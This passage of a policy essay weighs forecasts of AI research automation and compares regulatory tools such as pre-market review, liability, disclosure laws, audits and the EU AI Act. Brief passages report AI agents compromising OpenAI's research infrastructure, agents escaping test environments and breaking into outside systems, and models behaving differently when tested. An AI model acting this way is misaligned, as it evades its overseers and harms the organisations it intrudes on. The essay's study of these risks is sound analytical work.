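There is good evidence in OpenAI's favour. If METR's time horizon for public models, up to 27 hours in November 2026, keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 430 hours by March 2028, or nearly 11 working weeks. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, it will reach about 130 hours, or a little over three. But METR's estimate comes from tasks with checkable answers, which research often lacks.

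Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work of that kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results. The researchers chose this form of grading partly because conference reviewing is inconsistent. When one conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

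The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying something new.

This is direct evidence against the "whole projects" reading, but it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

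The table combines each starting rate with a factor for the evidence. The factors are illustrative judgements.

| Reading of the goal | Factor | Starting from AI work claims (29%) | Starting from self-driving cars (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 20 | 89% | 71% |
| Whole projects | 4 | 62% | 33% |
| Full replacement | 1 | 29% | 11% |

The factor of 20 for "shared work" reflects how close it already is. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. For "whole projects", the rapid trend outweighs the two rejected papers, but not by enough to justify a large factor. The factor of 1 for "full replacement" means the evidence for and against it is roughly balanced. OpenAI's agents are improving quickly, but people still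 set the company's research priorities.

The AI work class already includes OpenAI's success with the research intern, so none of the factors includes it. Counting it twice would make the goal look more likely than it is.

For "whole projects", the AI work claims are the closer match, since an automated researcher doesn't need roads or permits. Giving them twice as much weight as the self-driving cars gives an estimate of 52%. OpenAI may also slow down on purpose. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

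The chance that OpenAI will ever deliver is higher. If the cut-off is ten years after its announcement, in October 2035, the self-driving companies give a starting rate of 44%, because three of the seven (Google, GM and Tesla) opened a driverless service within ten years of their first promise. The AI work claims give 43%, because two of the five have come true so far, if Anthropic's late arrival at 90% AI-written code counts. Applying the same factor of four to the odds raises these rates to 76% and 75%. The true figure is probably higher, because the other three AI claims are recent and may yet come true.

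Individual forecasters disagree more sharply about a harder milestone, an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress runs far ahead of its past rate. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 that leads to AI better than any human expert, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. OpenAI could deliver an automated researcher without causing an explosion, so a forecaster can, without contradiction, give OpenAI's goal a higher probability than either man gives the explosion.

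### Few cases and a free choice of class

These numbers are less precise than they look. A scorer could reasonably say that OpenAI delivered its research intern only "in weaker form", because OpenAI chose the definition and measured the result itself. The AI work class would then have no successes in five, and its starting rate would fall from 29% to 14%. The estimate for "whole projects" would fall from 62% to 40%.

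Even if every grade is right, one success in five is compatible with very different underlying rates. Under the assumption behind Laplace's rule, the true rate has a 90% chance of lying between 6% and 58%. A forecaster who reports 29% should report that range too.

The cases also depend on one another. Two of the five AI work claims are Amodei's, and both concern code. Self-driving companies watched their rivals, hired one another's engineers and ran into the same rare situations. By a standard formula, if the outcomes of any two cases have a correlation of *r*, then *n* cases carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 failed promises count as 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8. Putting 1.8 failures into Laplace's rule gives the next promise a 26% chance of being kept, compared with 7% if all 12 failures were independent. The correlation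 is invented, but the calculation shows why a long list of related failures shouldn't make anyone nearly certain that the next attempt will fail.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the arithmetic. A critic of OpenAI could pick self-driving cars and report 33%, while a supporter could pick the AI work claims and report 62%. The supporter could also use only OpenAI's earlier goal for automating research, which it met. One success in one case gives 67% before any other evidence.

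No formula identifies the right class, but a forecaster can choose the classes before calculating and publish the result for each. The results move closer together as evidence accumulates. With a factor of 100, starting rates of 29% and 11% become 98% and 93%. If the results remain far apart, as they do for "whole projects", the forecaster should look for better evidence instead of arguing about the class.

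### Whether older cases still apply

AI may now be advancing so quickly that promises from 2016, or even from 2025, are a poor guide. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations.

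If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, past forecasts could soon prove far too late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive because it assumes the acceleration compounds, which METR's single estimate can't show.

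Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in November 2026, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024, but had since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

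Patel accepts that AI has been better at settling questions than at asking new ones, but he argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want proofs partly for the ideas they lead to, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models, which it can measure. He also thinks many advances come from combining existing ideas. A friend who works in AI told him that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

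That is a good reason to expect fast progress on the measurable parts of AI research. But checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a training idea at full scale can take a great deal. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other obstacles. Someone also still has to choose which large experiments to run.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They add that institutions can shorten such delays through reform. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the experiment with the two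 rejected papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run.

Patel's position overlaps with that of Kapoor and colleagues more than it seems to. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work, and says that current models lack basic learning abilities. Patel mainly disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about whether success on problems whose answers can be checked will soon carry over to research as a whole.

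A forecaster can use the two arguments for different announcements. OpenAI could build its automated researcher without a regulator's approval or a change in customers' habits, so Patel's argument is a reason to give less weight to self-driving cars. If a company announces that AI will halve the time patients wait for treatment, hospitals have to reorganise before the claim can come true. Watson for Oncology remains relevant there, however capable the new model is.

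The dispute about open-ended research should become easier to settle, because Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. If expert reviewers accept some of the resulting papers, a forecaster should raise the estimate for "whole projects" well above 52%. Further rejections of papers from much stronger models would be a reason to lower it.

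## What policymakers can require before relying on an announcement

A government needs more than a forecaster's estimate to decide what to do, because the two possible mistakes cause different harm. Dismissing a true capability claim leaves the country unprepared, while accepting a false safety claim leaves people exposed to a danger they think someone has dealt with.

### Acting at 20% and refusing at 80%

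In an invented example, a health ministry hears two announcements. In one, a company says its next AI model will be able to break into hospital computers unaided, and an official thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. The ministry can repair the weakest hospital software now for $10 million. If the model arrives, attacks will cost $200 million without the repairs and $40 million with them.

Another company sells an AI that sets drug doses, and says a safeguard stops it from ever choosing a dangerous dose. The official thinks there is an 80% chance that this is true. Hospitals now pay pharmacists $30 million to check the doses. If the checks stop and the safeguard doesn't work, the harm will total $400 million.

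| Decision | Cost now ($m) | Expected loss ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone | 0 | 20% × 200 = 40 | 40 |
| Repair the software | 10 | 20% × 40 = 8 | 18 |
| Rely on the safeguard | 0 | 20% × 400 = 80 | 80 |
| Keep the pharmacists | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The official should make the repairs even though the model probably won't arrive, because they are worthwhile if its chance of arriving is above about 6% (10 ÷ 160). The official should also keep the pharmacists, even though the safeguard probably works. Dropping them is worthwhile only if the chance that the safeguard works is above 92.5%, because the expected loss then falls below $30 million.

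An independent test can close that gap. Suppose 90% of working safeguards would pass the test, but only 20% of faulty ones would. A pass multiplies the odds that a safeguard works by 4.5, from 4 to 1 to 18 to 1, which raises the probability from 80% to about 95%. The hospitals could then reasonably stop the checks.

The answer depends on the costs, not on whether the claim is about capability or safety. If the repairs cost $50 million, they would not be worth making at 20%. Before a ministry stops training radiologists because a company has promised software to replace them, it should demand as much evidence for that capability claim as it would for the drug safeguard.

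Governments have four main ways to get such evidence:

| Tool | When the company has to produce evidence | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before sale | Before customers can buy the product | A regulator |
| Liability afterwards | When someone sues or an agency brings a case | A court or agency |
| Required disclosure | At release and after serious incidents | Officials and the public |
| Outside audit | At regular intervals | An auditor |

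### Proof before sale

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. Companies can sell most low-risk devices without review. They usually have to show that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a high-risk device, they have to show that it is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. A company can't sell a device without the required evidence, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that the device fails.

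The FDA used this power against Theranos. In 2015 its inspectors concluded that the company's tiny blood-collection tube was a medical device that the agency had not cleared, and Theranos stopped using the tube except for its one cleared test.

Companies can avoid review by fitting a product into an exempt category. The 2026 wellness guidance allows this for some glucose wearables, and the exemption for laboratory-developed tests allowed it for most of Theranos's tests. Review also delays products that work. Patients who would have benefited from a device during the delay rarely know it, so officials hear much less from them than from people injured by a bad device.

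Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what share of devices are harmful. Suppose companies develop 100 devices, and review takes two years and stops every harmful one. Each good device prevents 50 injuries a year. Each harmful one causes 200 a year and, without review, would stay on sale for two years before anyone noticed the harm.

- **If 40 are harmful**, review prevents 16,000 injuries (40 × 200 × 2) and its delay costs 6,000 (60 × 50 × 2).
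- **If 10 are harmful**, review prevents 4,000 injuries and its delay costs 9,000.

Review therefore makes the most sense where failures are common, severe and hard for buyers to detect. Anthropic argues that this is now true of the most capable AI models. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

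### Liability afterwards

American securities law is lenient towards forecasts largely because of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Under its safe harbor for forward-looking statements, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

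Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts so that companies could share their plans without facing a lawsuit over every missed target. As a result, a listed company risks little by announcing an optimistic date. The safe harbor could cover a forecast such as "we expect our analyzer to run 200 tests by next year", but not a claim about the present such as "our analyzer runs 200 tests". It also doesn't cover companies selling shares to the public for the first time, unlisted start-ups such as Theranos, or cases that the SEC itself brings.

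Enforcement has therefore concentrated on what companies say their AI already does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the SEC accused them of making false claims about their use of AI. They did not admit or deny the charges.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, requires advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general writing, slightly better than random guessing.

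California brought the best-known case about self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can threaten to stop a company's sales. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in advertisements (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran, and the DMV said they still couldn't, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

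The judge wrote that the Autopilot name followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", and proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that the DMV softened this penalty by putting the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and giving Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". Tesla could instead have confirmed that its cars could operate without a person actively monitoring them, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla objected that no customer had come forward to complain.

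In February 2026 the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and would avoid suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver has to supervise.

The case changed what Tesla tells buyers, but about ten years after the company launched Autopilot. It concerned names that described cars already on sale, not Musk's missed dates, so the outcome doesn't make it any riskier for an executive to promise that full autonomy will arrive next year.

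### Required disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It also creates a state office that can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

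The text of California Legislature's *SB 53* treats a false safety statement and a broken safety promise differently:

| What a large developer does | Whether SB 53 penalises it |
|---|---|
| Makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Falsely claims to be following its own framework | Yes, with the same exception |
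| Breaks a rule in its framework | Yes |
| Removes a rule from its framework | No, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Breaks a promise it made in an interview and meant at the time | Not by that fact alone |

A promise therefore has legal force only while it is in the company's framework. If Anthropic's old promise to pause had been in a framework under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped it, but would have had to publish the change and a justification. OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team would have been enforceable only if OpenAI had included it in a framework.

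New York's law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The state has cut the law's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes, so publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably deter it more than the fine does.

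An older disclosure rule shows how such a law can work. The federal government requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company filed reports that left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty. Officials could catch the omission because the car had recorded video of the crash. If an AI company gives a misleading account of its internal tests, there may be no evidence that an outsider can find.

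Penalties for false statements may also lead companies to say less. A contributor to the discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives a company a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This would be a loss, because governments learn about new dangers partly from what executives say in interviews. The good-faith exception reduces the risk of speaking honestly, and a company still has to cover certain subjects in its framework and reports, though it can write about them vaguely.

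Companies would be more likely to withhold forecasts if governments fined them for the ones they missed. The date Amodei predicted for AI-written code was too early for most companies, but his prediction warned people of a real trend. The threat of a fine would have encouraged him to keep the date to himself. A better rule would leave honest forecasts alone, punish false statements about the present, and require a company to say publicly when it has missed or changed a safety commitment.

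### Outside audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Under SB 315, they must be audited every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also covers auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires an anonymous channel for employees to report problems.

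Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a member of the public can't sue over a missing or careless audit.

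The audit checks whether a company complies with the law's framework requirements, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year even if its results were poor.

No AI company has yet been audited under the law, but financial auditing shows what can go wrong. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the American firm BF Borgers from auditing listed companies, after finding that it had failed to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who is easy to satisfy can attract more clients.

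Who chooses the auditor can greatly affect what an audit reports. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how pollution audits worked for some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck part of their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors hired by factories in the usual way, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

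Anthropic's June framework proposes a similar system for AI, which would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Illinois, by contrast, lets each developer hire its own auditor.

### The European Commission's powers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

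The Commission may soon use these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It was still assessing the replies in early December, but formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

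The AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers these incidents, in which both companies' agents escaped during testing. If it does, a company could cause harm with an unreleased model and face no penalty under the Act. Stanciuc cites unnamed Bloomberg sources who said the incidents could still show that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

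### Rules that begin with a test result

A government can write a rule before it knows whether an announcement is true by having a duty begin when a model reaches a certain test result. For example, if an independent tester finds that a model can break into a simulated hospital network unaided, the rule could require its developer to restrict access to that ability before releasing the model. Because the duty depends on the test result, a developer can't avoid it by playing down what the model can do or trigger it by boasting. If no model ever reaches that result, the rule imposes very little burden.

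Policymakers can use the same approach to lift a duty. The invented hospitals could keep their pharmacists until the dose-setting AI passed a test. California does something similar with driverless cars. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to deploy the cars to the public. The state can also take permission away, as it did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the crash in 2023.

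For language models, the American state laws rely mainly on a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used in training. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to IRMI. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins and has little room to dispute it. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations.

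A test of dangerous abilities measures the risk more directly, but it can lag behind a model that improves quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold (2^(6/4)) between tests six months apart. Suppose officials think models become dangerous when they can complete 90-hour hacking tasks. A model that scored just under that limit in January could complete tasks of about 250 hours by July. To avoid this, the duty should begin at about 32 hours (90 ÷ 2.8), or the tests should be more frequent.

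Companies can also game the tests. A company advertising a model wants a high score, but one that would face costly duties if its model scored high wants a low score, and may not try hard to bring out everything the model can do. The tester therefore needs enough access and computing power to look for the model's best performance, and should keep some tasks secret. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

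The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes a regulatory proposal that OpenAI published in June. It finds that the plan for overriding state laws is far more detailed than the plans for measuring models, defining thresholds and setting up assessors. Congress could enact the override of state laws immediately, but the safety requirements would have to wait for tests and institutions that don't yet exist.

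### The dispute over Amodei's plan

Amodei's November 2026 plan would put many of these tools into federal law. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would use regulation to keep out competitors.

Sacks's main argument is that large companies can absorb fixed costs more easily. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. He also said such rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

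David Sacks objects in particular to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a bill that Anthropic drafted. The threshold is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller companies over time. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years.

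Sacks would rather rely on product liability and market pressure to discipline AI companies. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without an approval regime or an exemption from competition law, because they are the frontier (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

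*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that complying with AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas. Both positions would leave Anthropic with more legal risk than a company trying to capture its regulator would normally accept.

Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $1 billion, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. Another reason is that a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

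Voluntary restraint has a different weakness, since a careless competitor can decline to take part. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes steps that Anthropic has already taken on its own, but argues that only a law can bind every developer. Amodei's defenders also argue that a company's size is a poor measure of the harm its model could do because, as safety advocates have long warned, people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

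Anthropic would benefit if compliance costs drove out smaller rivals, but that doesn't show that the rules would fail to protect people. Anthropic says its June framework would have an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover, and would limit the agency's discretion. The agency could use these reviews to raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Congress could also add the $500 million revenue test that California and New York use for their heaviest duties. That test would exempt most start-ups, even if they built a dangerous model.

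The two sides may be able to agree on rules for the largest developers. Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). It is harder to set rules for a small company when a test shows that its model has dangerous abilities. Exempting the company would leave the public at risk, but imposing the full set of duties could put it out of business. A government could limit the burden by paying for the test and requiring only safeguards against the dangers it finds.
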